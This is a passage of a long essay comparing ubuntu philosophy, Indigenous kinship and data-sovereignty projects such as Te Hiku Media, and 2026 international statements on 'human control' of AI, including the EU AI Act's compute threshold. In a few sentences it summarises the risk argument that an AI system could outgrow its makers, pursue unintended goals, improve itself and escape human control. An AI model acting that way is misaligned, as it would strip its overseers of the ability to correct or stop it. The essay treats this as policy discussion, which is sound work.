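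The test from Hendrycks and colleagues is more individualist, since it measures what a system can do without outside help.

### Could a machine become a person?

On Menkiti's view, a machine could not be a person even if a whole village had accepted it and come to rely on it, because he requires a human organism as well as a community. This raises the question of how much his account of personhood depends on the biological requirement.

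Menkiti's reason for excluding animals suggests how a machine might qualify for personhood. He argues that the rights that go with justice belong to beings with a capacity for moral sense, which they show by carrying out duties to others in everyday life. Animals have no such duties. A future machine might, if people gave it responsibilities and it met them because it understood why they mattered. If the biological condition were dropped, such a machine could become a candidate for personhood, though not at release. It would first have to meet its obligations for a long time, among people who recognised that it had done so.

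Gyekye was writing about human beings, but extending his view to machines would make it easier for a new machine to qualify as a person. He thinks a person has a capacity for moral judgment before achieving anything in the community, so a machine that really had that capacity would have it from the start. Mhlambi's view, as Wright summarizes it, also leaves room for machines, because an AI's claim to personhood would depend on its service to its community. On this view, an AI would lose that status by engaging in surveillance.

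Later writers have used ubuntu to think about robots. Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, draw on it for a relational account of how robots could matter morally. *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) is more sceptical. It argues that people become fully human through equality, solidarity and reciprocity, which they can't have with a robot, so robots are a moral concern if they replace human company. Metz's theory gives the sceptics some support, because caring for people in his sense means acting for their sake, and a program that produces sympathetic sentences may not be doing that.

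None of this decides whether a machine is AGI, because the common definitions don't require it to be a person. Someone who accepts Menkiti's view could agree that a system outperforms everyone at every mental task and still deny that it is a person. A Chewa speaker might similarly say that a clever machine lacks *nzelu*, although *nzelu* is a word for intelligence, not personhood.

### A health model trained on a village's records

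To compare the two approaches on a single decision, suppose researchers want to release a model that predicts kidney disease, trained on a clinic's records of 1,000 villagers. Twenty of the villagers will become seriously ill within five years. With everyone's records, the model identifies 18 of them in time for treatment. But 50 villagers have refused to let the researchers use their records. Many of these 50 have a rare form of the disease, so without their records the model identifies only 12 of the 20.

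| Situation | Individual consent and benefit | Relationships and communal duties |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers asked nobody and will sell the model abroad | Don't release it | Don't release it |
| Everyone agreed, and the clinic will treat the people it finds | Release it | Release it |
| Everyone in the records agreed, but lenders could use the model to turn down their relatives elsewhere | Probably release it | Wait until the relatives have had a say |
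| A village meeting agreed, but 50 people refused | Release the version that finds 12 | Perhaps release the version that finds 18 |

The verdicts are the same in the first two cases, which probably cover many real decisions. *Letting people consent* and *looking after the community* lead to the same decision when everybody agrees and gains. *The Ubuntu Way*, which discusses AI in health research, finds similarities between ubuntu's concern for participants' welfare and international research ethics. According to the paper, the difference is that Western ethics bases respect for people on their being separate beings who reason, while ubuntu bases it on their being members of a community.

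The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes how writers use ubuntu to challenge the idea of consent as a one-off transaction between a person and a data collector. Data about one person affects others, so individuals can't fully exercise data rights alone. A careful individualist could also object to releasing a person's data by counting the harm to each of their relatives. That would protect the relatives, but it wouldn't give them a part in the decision, as ubuntu's relational approach does.

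The refusals produce the sharpest conflict, with the treatment of six people at stake, and the relational philosophers may disagree about them. Menkiti's view could make sharing one's records an obligation to the community. Gyekye would let the village override the refusals only as an exception. Metz's theory counts against both taking records from people who said no, which is hardly a joint project, and leaving six neighbours untreated, which is hardly caring. He does not say how to weigh these two concerns. A follower of Metz might side with the individualist against a follower of Menkiti.

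Even a model that everyone agreed to could later fail a relational test. *Beyond the Algorithm*, on clinical AI in Africa, argues that accuracy isn't enough if a tool ignores a patient's family obligations or ability to follow its advice. The kidney model might correctly tell a woman to attend a clinic 40 kilometres away three times a week, even though she alone looks after four grandchildren. A benchmark of correct diagnoses would not measure this problem, though a good doctor anywhere would notice it.

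### Is ubuntu too vague, or too recent?

Critics often call ubuntu vague, and the health example partly supports them, since "harmony" supports more than one verdict. Metz responds by stating a principle precisely enough to test. In a reply to critics, Metz (2025) maintains that the principle accounts for moral intuitions at least as well as standard forms of utilitarianism and Kantianism, and often better. This precision also exposes the theory to more specific objections. Molefe, in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, argues that a theory based entirely on relationships fails to value the individual for her own sake. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz rejects metaphysics as a basis for ethics but relies on it when he derives moral status from properties that confer value.

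Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi attacked ubuntu more radically in *The end of ubuntu* (2013). They argued that South Africa's political elite uses ubuntu to tell a "narrative of return", in which Africans lived harmoniously, Europeans conquered them, and independence lets them live authentically again. Such stories, they said, leave little room for other ways of being African and have ended badly elsewhere on the continent. They also thought ubuntu needs small, close-knit communities, which industry and modern life have largely destroyed.

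Gyekye's account of an earlier generation fits the political part of this criticism. After independence, leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor claimed that traditional communal life foreshadowed the socialism they already favoured. Gyekye thought their view of communal life left no apparent room for individual rights.

Metz accepts much of what Matolino and Kwindingwi say about politicians but denies that it discredits the philosophy. People have misused the theory of evolution to argue against helping the poor, but the theory is still true. He also points out that ubuntu has always included hospitality to strangers, so it can't apply only among people who know each other. He suggests modern versions of old customs: instead of *letsema*, a government could coordinate builders, book donors and retired volunteers to set up school libraries.

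Metz also addresses bureaucracy, where a clerk who treats people as numbers seems to lack ubuntu. But a state that helped people according to how well they got on with the clerk would be worse, and standard rules let a state serve far more people. Metz concludes that a state may give up some closeness to care better for people's lives. By the same reasoning, an impersonal AI system that diagnosed millions of patients could show more ubuntu than a few friendly doctors. This makes the theory usable in a modern society, but it also revives the objection that the theory is vague, because an official could defend almost any cold system by saying it gives up closeness to provide better care.

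### Dissent, and speaking for a continent

Menkiti's view is the most dangerous for dissenters, because it holds that becoming a person requires complying with a community's norms and having others recognise that compliance. A woman who refuses a role her elders assign her might then count as less of a person. *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer* (Manzini, 2018) rejects his account, arguing that it marginalises people by gender, disability or sexuality. If engineers built the same idea into an AI system that scored people's service to their community, the system could punish nonconformity on a larger scale than any village could.

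Gyekye's view protects individuals more, since it gives them some rights and the capacity to reject their community's values. Oyowe (2013) asks a harder question, whether an ubuntu theory can ground individual freedom and human rights at all, as Metz promises it can. The debate continues in Ani's (2026) *Where Communitarianism Stops*, which describes a first wave of radical African communitarians and a second, moderate one. By Ani's account, Matolino first denied that the second wave existed, then praised it, and then argued for a liberal position while asking readers not to call him a liberal.

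These disputes make it hard to present ubuntu as the African view on any subject. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that treating ubuntu as Africa's only intellectual contribution hides a line of thinkers who were more interested in movement and encounters with strangers. Some of them reject sharp boundaries between human and non-human, and the article suggests that their ideas could help people imagine a future human who is "dispersed" across bodies and technologies. This challenges the idea of a self-contained agent more directly than anything in Menkiti, who firmly separates humans from non-humans.

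Metz has a good answer to the complaint about representation. He says a moral theory can be justified whatever its origin and however many people believe it, just as water is H2O everywhere even though people in one place discovered this. But if ubuntu is a theory for everyone, its merits are not evidence that Africans understand persons or machines differently from other people. Philosophical texts can't replace interviews and surveys as evidence of what people in Lagos or Kigali think.

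### African writing on advanced AI

Recent African work is often as critical of how people use ubuntu as of AI. Nyamnjoh (2025), at the University of Cape Town, warns that adding ubuntu to AI ethics uncritically risks tokenism, and wants scholars to use it to shift power and question inequality. An example of tokenism would be a company adding the words *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* to a finished policy without changing anything else. *Whose responsibility?*, a review from an African perspective, argues that institutions in richer countries have come to define "responsible AI" by default. It says that African scholars are examining the term to show that its dominant meaning isn't universal, not to reject it outright. One could also argue that the dominant meaning of "AGI" isn't universal.

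Other Africans take catastrophic risk seriously without any special theory of the person. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, for example, works on extreme risks from AI. The usual argument is that a system might become more capable than people, pursue something they didn't intend, and be impossible to stop. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system is a person or belongs to a community. Menkiti, Gyekye and Metz all give reasons to think that human extinction would be terrible, so ubuntu is compatible with concern about extinction.

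They may still compete for attention. A health ministry with two AI specialists could assign them to protect patients' data or to study what would happen if a foreign laboratory lost control of its most advanced system. The right choice depends more on how likely the disaster is and whether the ministry could do anything about it than on its view of what a person is.

Mhlambi's willingness to build AI slowly would also appeal to someone who fears human extinction from AI, because it allows more time for safety research. But consensus and safety are different goals. Someone who cared only about consensus would release a system that had failed its safety tests if everyone consulted approved it.

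## Indigenous proposals for kinship with machines and control of data

Menkiti's account of relational personhood includes only humans. But many Indigenous peoples of North America and the Pacific count animals, plants and stones among their relatives, and some of their writers have asked whether AI could be a relative too. Others, especially in New Zealand, have focused on who controls the recordings and records used to train AI.

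### Three arguments in one essay

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responds to a manifesto by Joi Ito, who also contrasted Shinto with Western religion to explain attitudes to robots. The four writers object that Ito put human flourishing first, and propose bringing AI into a wider "circle of relationships" instead of treating it as a tool or a slave. Three of them then argue separately, drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought.

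Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, respells *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, as *ʻĀIna* to suggest that people should treat AI as they treat whatever feeds them. In the Hawaiian story she tells, the taro plant grew from the buried body of a stillborn child, Hāloa, and has fed every generation since. Her standard is *pono*, or right balance, which people judge by the health of the land and the community. She says AI currently increases only the wealth and *mana* (power and prestige) of its developers, and she asks for a relationship that gives something back. Her argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, since people value taro for feeding them.

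Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes about a conscious machine that might exist in the future. Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate, but the division is not fixed. A toy is animate while a child plays with it, and a record player is animate although a radio is not. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people could accept AI as kin, Goulet began working out kinship terms, such as *nisîmis* for an AI that was a younger brother or sister. Goulet would accept one himself, "but with a proviso": he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. Pechawis asks people to find a conscious machine a place in the family, teach it Cree and perhaps invite it to ceremonies. Most of the Native friends he consulted at a dinner party opposed the idea, some vehemently.

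Suzanne Kite draws on Lakota thought to argue that people can perceive spirits in other things but can't create them. Engineers therefore can't give a machine a spirit by making it more intelligent, though it might already have one, as stones do. Her grandfather spoke of stones as ancestors that know things and want to help. Kite says that because computers are made of metal and stone, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. She asks people to reconsider how they treat every part of the machine, including the ground its materials came from. She also describes *huŋká*, a ceremony for making human relatives. Anyone who wants to take part must first consider whether they can provide the feast and gifts.

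If a clinic planned to replace an old AI system, it could follow Arista's argument by asking whether the system had benefited the community as well as the vendor. Pechawis's argument would apply only if the system were self-aware, in which case the clinic would have to ask what it owed the system as a relative. Following Kite's argument, the clinic would consider where the system's metals came from and where they will go next.

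### The 2019 workshops

The essay helped start two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu in 2019, which led to the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020). "Protocol" here means a community's rules for starting and maintaining relationships. Thirty-five people accepted invitations, including members of Hawaiian, Māori, Cree, Lakota, Cherokee, Aboriginal Australian and Basque communities and a few non-Indigenous collaborators. The main funder was CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The organisers chose engineers, artists, language keepers and others already interested in both Indigenous culture and digital technology, so the group was not a representative sample of Indigenous opinion.

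"Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper" declines to offer a single Indigenous view because each people's knowledge grows out of a particular territory, and because scholars have done harm by merging different peoples' practices into one. None of its contributors claimed to speak for their own community. It collects fourteen separate contributions, including essays, poems and a prototype phone app that names objects in Hawaiian.

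Seven guidelines come closest to a common position. One is that each community should decide AI's place in the circle of relationships by its own protocols. Another is that communities must control how others collect, analyse and use their data.

One contribution, a short story by the engineer Michael Running Wolf, depicts local control that is also coercive. In it, a newly sovereign Hawaiʻi makes every visitor use an AI guide, penalises people for speaking other languages in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

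The setting also affects what people say about AI. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) describes three Māori and Pacific gatherings in 2020. Participants at a university discussed AI's risks and benefits. Those who talked while restoring a carved post or drinking kava went on to deeper questions, such as whether any gods were associated with AI.

### What Abundant Intelligences has done since

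Jason Edward Lewis, one of the essay's writers, and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga now direct Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that aims to design AI from Indigenous knowledge. Its Canadian grant is worth more than $22 million, according to SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI*, and runs from March 2023 to February 2029. The programme lists 48 researchers in Canada, the United States and New Zealand.

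Local groups called "pods" do the research, and *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) describes four of them. The Hawaiian pod took up Arista's *ʻĀIna* and is working on software that combines soil science with traditional farming knowledge to help people look after land. A Lakota pod studies how a dreamer and an AI tool might make art together.

So far the programme's visible results are mostly meetings, plans and training. It held an artists' residency in 2023 and a ten-day gathering of more than 60 people in New Zealand in late 2024. In July 2026 it ran a conference with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, where participants in Mila's training course presented tools designed to run inside a community without sending data out. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes one of them, a dental care app that stores health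 records locally. These tools apply ideas about data control but don't express a new idea of intelligence.

That may be because the programme scheduled its main technical work for its last two years, starting in March 2027. Lewis and colleagues also admit that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may be too difficult, or may not change AI in the ways they hope.

### A speech recogniser that belongs to five tribes

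Te Hiku Media already has a working system for transcribing Māori speech. The organization began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five local *iwi* (tribes). Staff wanted to transcribe decades of recordings of native speakers, but doing it by hand was too slow, so they decided to train a computer to do it.

The team first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud. They later held a public campaign to find more voices. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, providing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

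Engineers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27 errors per 100 words to 10 as the team adopted a newer design and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

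But the team doesn't release a model just because its error rate has improved. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. One new model scored better overall but no longer spelled such words reliably. It wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish, and the language specialists held it back. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every *h* sound as *h*, and fixed the problem by adding more regional Māori and artificial recordings that switch between languages.

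Invented numbers show how an average can hide such a failure. Suppose a tenth of the words in a test come from far northern speakers and the old model gets 12% of everyone's words wrong. The new one gets 19% of theirs wrong but only 9% of everyone else's:

new error rate = 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 19% = 10%

The model has improved on average and become worse for the people who own it.

### The guardianship licence

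Te Hiku follows the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It looks after recordings for the speakers and their ancestors and descendants, and doesn't consider itself the owner. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku's licence bars uses such as discrimination and surveillance, and that contributors keep ownership of what they gave. For the transcription service, Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* leaves guardianship of a recording with whoever submitted it, and that person decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the system.

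This is a form of Indigenous data sovereignty. In cloud computing, "data sovereignty" means that data falls under the law of the country where it is stored. Indigenous advocates want data to fall under the laws and customs of the people it came from, wherever it is stored. In 2018 an international workshop in Botswana set out four principles for this, known as CARE: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

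In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku gives a practical reason for limiting outside access to Māori language data. Anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training AI that Google then sells. Te Hiku fears that Māori speakers would lose control of their language data and then have to pay for products built from it. But Te Hiku works with outsiders on agreed terms. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets conditions for a joint project with the national broadcaster, including that nobody makes money from access to the recordings.

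### Two forms of respect

Treating a machine as kin changes what people think it is, while data sovereignty changes who makes decisions about it, and either can exist without the other. Te Hiku's engineers can regard their model as ordinary software and still owe a great deal to the elders whose voices trained it. Likewise, a company could call its chatbot a little sister while still keeping every recording its customers make.

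Promises about data are also easier to check than kinship, because an auditor can find out who holds the recordings and whether the language specialists can block a release. An investigator checking Kite's version of kinship could at least start with the mines.

### Does either change what AGI is?

The writers who argue for kinship with machines mostly don't try to redefine AGI. Kite says that questions about which beings are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship become irrelevant. Arista proposes judging an AI by whether it is good for people and land, a test that a system could fail even if it outperformed everyone at every mental task. Pechawis imports his idea of "strong AI" from Wikipedia's article on AGI, but he makes consciousness part of it, which the common definitions of AGI don't.

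In Abundant Intelligences, Lewis and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition because it makes intelligence the property of a single, self-contained agent. They think intelligence depends just as much on the community and surroundings in which an agent acts. If so, we can't say whether a model is generally intelligent without specifying where and among whom it acts, since the same model might be intelligent in Auckland but not in Kaitāia.

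Legg and Hutter's agent can be a group, but someone still has to decide who and what counts as part of it. Te Hiku's reliable transcripts come from a model working with the specialists who caught *haka mua*. A radio station choosing a transcription service would want to test the model and specialists together, while a transcriber worried about losing a job would want to know what the model can do alone. Both tests are reasonable, so the relational view seems to add a measure of what the group can do without making a measure of the model alone meaningless. Lewis and colleagues haven't yet said how to measure what the group can do.

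They also object that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement about intelligence that went on to rank racial groups by average IQ. That is a good reason to be careful about how people use such definitions, but a weaker reason to reject Legg and Hutter's, because they compared ten definitions and their formula doesn't rank groups of people.

Data sovereignty limits what a laboratory may train an AGI on. It can also affect who decides whether a system has passed a test of AGI. If such a test included understanding spoken Māori, an examiner using the average error rate might have passed the model that Te Hiku's specialists held back, even if both used the same definition of AGI.

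### Could kinship excuse treating products as persons?

A company might welcome the idea that its product is a relative, because customers may trust a relative more than a tool, hesitate to switch it off, and blame it instead of the company when something goes wrong. One of Pechawis's dinner guests had a related worry about making kin of a technology that people had already developed for exploitation.

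The proponents reply, fairly convincingly, that kinship gives the makers more obligations. Kinship also doesn't make something a human person, since stones can be kin, and Goulet would not treat every relative alike. Under the workshop guidelines, a company can't declare its own product a relative, because each community decides that by its own protocols. This protects communities that have and use such protocols, but does little for a lonely customer elsewhere who hears only that the chatbot is family.

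### Can small communities influence frontier laboratories?

Pechawis acknowledges that Indigenous people, who make up about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of that of the United States, would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI even in the best case. He proposes teaching advanced machines Indigenous languages and values, which assumes that the machines will be curious and their owners willing. Lewis is more hopeful. He told Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council that AI is arguably the first major technological revolution in the West that Indigenous peoples have the capacity to help shape fully.

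The evidence so far suggests that communities can change the rules that apply to them, and sometimes those that apply to others. After the Tulalip Tribes negotiated access to health data with Washington State, the state began adding a section on tribal data sovereignty to every data-sharing agreement it signs, according to Animikii's *News spanning the theory to the practice of Indigenous Data Governance* (2026). Communities can also refuse AI projects on their land, though a developer can still build a data centre elsewhere. Currier quotes a report from March 2026 that the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma's council voted 24 to 0 to halt generative AI and very large data centres on its land.

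Even Te Hiku depends on outsiders for some of its tools. Its speech recogniser used a design from Mozilla and then one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The Māori computer scientist Te Taka Keegan thinks building an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much. He suggests adapting existing models through controlled access to Māori collections, as Sapignoli and Hudson report.

### Does restricting data harm the language?

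If the best Māori recordings stay out of commercial training data, the assistants that most people use may speak worse Māori. Some Māori speakers already use these assistants. At a national performing arts festival in 2025, one group performed a haka about AI that they had partly composed with ChatGPT and then refined. Te Hiku also acknowledges that communities that withhold knowledge to protect it may keep it from their own people. About 84% of the members of its five tribes live outside the far north, so it puts much of its material online for them.

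Te Hiku's main reply is that more data doesn't guarantee a better service, because a model trained on poor or biased material can spread mistakes to learners. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that global companies have a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation and that no proficient speakers help to create their tools. Te Hiku's own tools were about 92% accurate at the time. A small collection can be enough for some purposes. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes how Keegan and a colleague built an effective synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings.

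This reply is convincing for speech tools, but less so for a general assistant that can explain a tax form or help with chemistry homework in Māori. Such an assistant needs far more than recordings, and Te Hiku hasn't built one. Te Hiku's success with speech tools also required decades of archived radio and a seven-year government grant of $13 million, as Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’* reports. Te Hiku is sharing its methods with other Indigenous communities, but one with a few hundred speakers and no archive might have to choose between a company's poor tool and none at all.

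## Who is meant by human control in international statements on AI

When Te Hiku's language specialists held back a faulty speech model, it was clear who controlled it. By contrast, when leaders and officials in China, Britain and the United States all promised some form of human control over AI in 2026, they rarely said which humans they meant. It could be the person using a system, the company that built it, the state that regulates it or a community that has to live with it. If a city wants an AI system to rank applicants for housing and one applicant refuses to be judged by it, humans are in control whether the city overrules her or agrees to exempt her.

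### "Controllable" in Chinese policy

In his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese President Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, official English version). He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". These are mostly things that states do. He put abuse and malicious use first and mentioned "loss of control" only near the end.

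The usual word in Chinese policy is 可控 (*kěkòng*, "controllable"), which doesn't specify who is in control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, explains that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two of its uses appear in a state media article, Chen and Gu (2026), *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. The founder of a Chinese chip company wants computing power to rest on "independence and controllability", apparently so that foreign governments can't cut it off. The article also cites official guidelines that require AI agents to be safe and controllable. An agent that ran on Chinese chips and ignored its instructions would be controllable in the founder's sense but not in the guidelines'.

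"Loss of control" (失控, *shīkòng*) is less ambiguous. Arcesati thinks it probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and says this was Xi's first known use of the term about AI. She is less sure that China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI pursues what its makers intend. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgment and power. By that standard, a society could lose control if its people stopped making decisions for themselves, even if they could still switch off every machine.

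The regulators' priorities seem narrower. Alvin Wang Graylin reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that people close to the regulators define "safety" as security and control of information, which includes keeping AI away from politically sensitive topics. He expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress with the regulators.

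### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In September Xi told Trump that they could continue the talks and jointly prevent misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", in the English wording of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese version uses 人类控制 ("control by humans"), which at least specifies humans, unlike 可控 ("controllable").

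On the same trip, Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, according to the paraphrase in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a president can want American officers to control American systems and still reject an international body that would control both. EconoTimes also notes that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

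Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a firmer agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders accepted that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Xinhua's accounts of the meeting don't mention this.

"Involved" is also a weaker term than "in control". If a system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer must approve each, the officer is involved in every decision but, with six seconds per target, probably controls few of them.

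An earlier agreement was more precise. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Very few people in either country can make that decision, so there is much less room for disagreement about who the human is.

### Elected governments, trained staff and poorer countries

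British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the proposal's four "guardrails". AI should do "what we want", and "we" should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

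Burnham puts recursive self-improvement first among the dangers and warns that people might not be able to control it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

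Burnham also partly defines "we" by saying he wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future. China belongs to the G20 and its government does not face competitive elections, so this phrase will be hard to keep in any text that Xi signs. "Humans must always retain control" would be much easier to keep because it leaves out what the two governments disagree on.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only binding law among these texts and the most exact about who the human is. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and exam marking, developers must design a system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies somebody by face at a distance, at least two people must generally confirm the match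 before anyone acts on it.

The human in control is therefore usually an employee, not the person affected by the decision. If a bank turns a woman down for a loan, she may be entitled to an explanation, but the power to override the decision lies with somebody at the bank. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems Bessent was talking about.

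The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 concentrates instead on spreading AI's benefits through access, skills and shared resources. It is voluntary, and nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from July 2024, likewise treats AI mainly as a means of development. It warns about bias and lost jobs, and calls for systems that suit African languages and needs. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments followed it with a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund.

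For a minister in a country with no frontier AI laboratory, control may depend less on being able to switch a system off than on having any say over systems that foreign companies run. Xi appealed to this concern in Shanghai, where he warned of "new historical injustice" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Graylin reports that the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promoted and hosts, has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

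| Text | Danger it puts first | Who is to be in control | Treatment of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Abuse and malicious use | States, acting together | Not named |
| Xinhua on the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | "Safety risks", unspecified | Humans, through the two governments | Not named |
| Proposed Manchester Compact, November 2026 | AI that improves itself | Developers, with experts and elected governments checking them | Not named |
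| EU AI Act, 2024 | Harm to health, safety and rights | Trained staff, and companies under official supervision | Replaced by "general-purpose AI model" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Unequal access to AI | Left mostly to each country | Not a category it relies on |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Exclusion and unsuitable foreign systems | African governments | Not a goal |

None of these texts calls for human control of AGI specifically. China has an agreed term for AGI and uses it in its Five-Year Plan, so its silence here can't come from lacking the concept. Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Leaving the term out helps diplomats because a promise about "AI" doesn't require anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

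### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Unlike definitions of AGI, this definition doesn't compare the model with people. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

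Engineers estimate the total from two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 300 billion parameters, it takes 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

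A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that is just as capable or change the threshold.

This approach transfers well between societies because a count of operations is the same in Shenzhen and Paris, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Greg Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" changed nothing under the Act, because no duty depends on that term. Lawmakers elsewhere have borrowed the method, and a 2025 California law and South Korea's AI rules both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, although the two places have quite different traditions of thought about persons and machines.

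The threshold's weakness is that it measures the computation used in training, not the model's ability. DeepSeek's V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it was released in December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Because Chinese laboratories are short of chips, a European regulator relying only on the threshold could identify an American model and miss a Chinese one of equal ability.

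### When the United States renamed AI

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American account of the talks used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But on September 26 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term", which doesn't commit China to using it, and suggested further discussion as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

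Three days later Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to adopt the new term. It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For the time being, existing legal definitions stayed as they were, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

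Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the new official usage also covers spam filters. An American official and an American researcher now mean different things by the term because of a presidential order rather than cultural differences.

The November talks show how this could cause trouble. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi speaks of 人工智能, the ordinary term for AI, while Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能, "super intelligence". A Chinese reader who knew only the researchers' meaning might think that Trump wanted to build a superhuman machine with China. The officials in the room presumably knew that both terms referred to the same technology, so they could still discuss it. The ambiguity would be harder to manage in a treaty, where a promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control might apply to nearly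 every computer program in government, or to a kind of system that the parties don't think exists yet.

### Asian values and the individual

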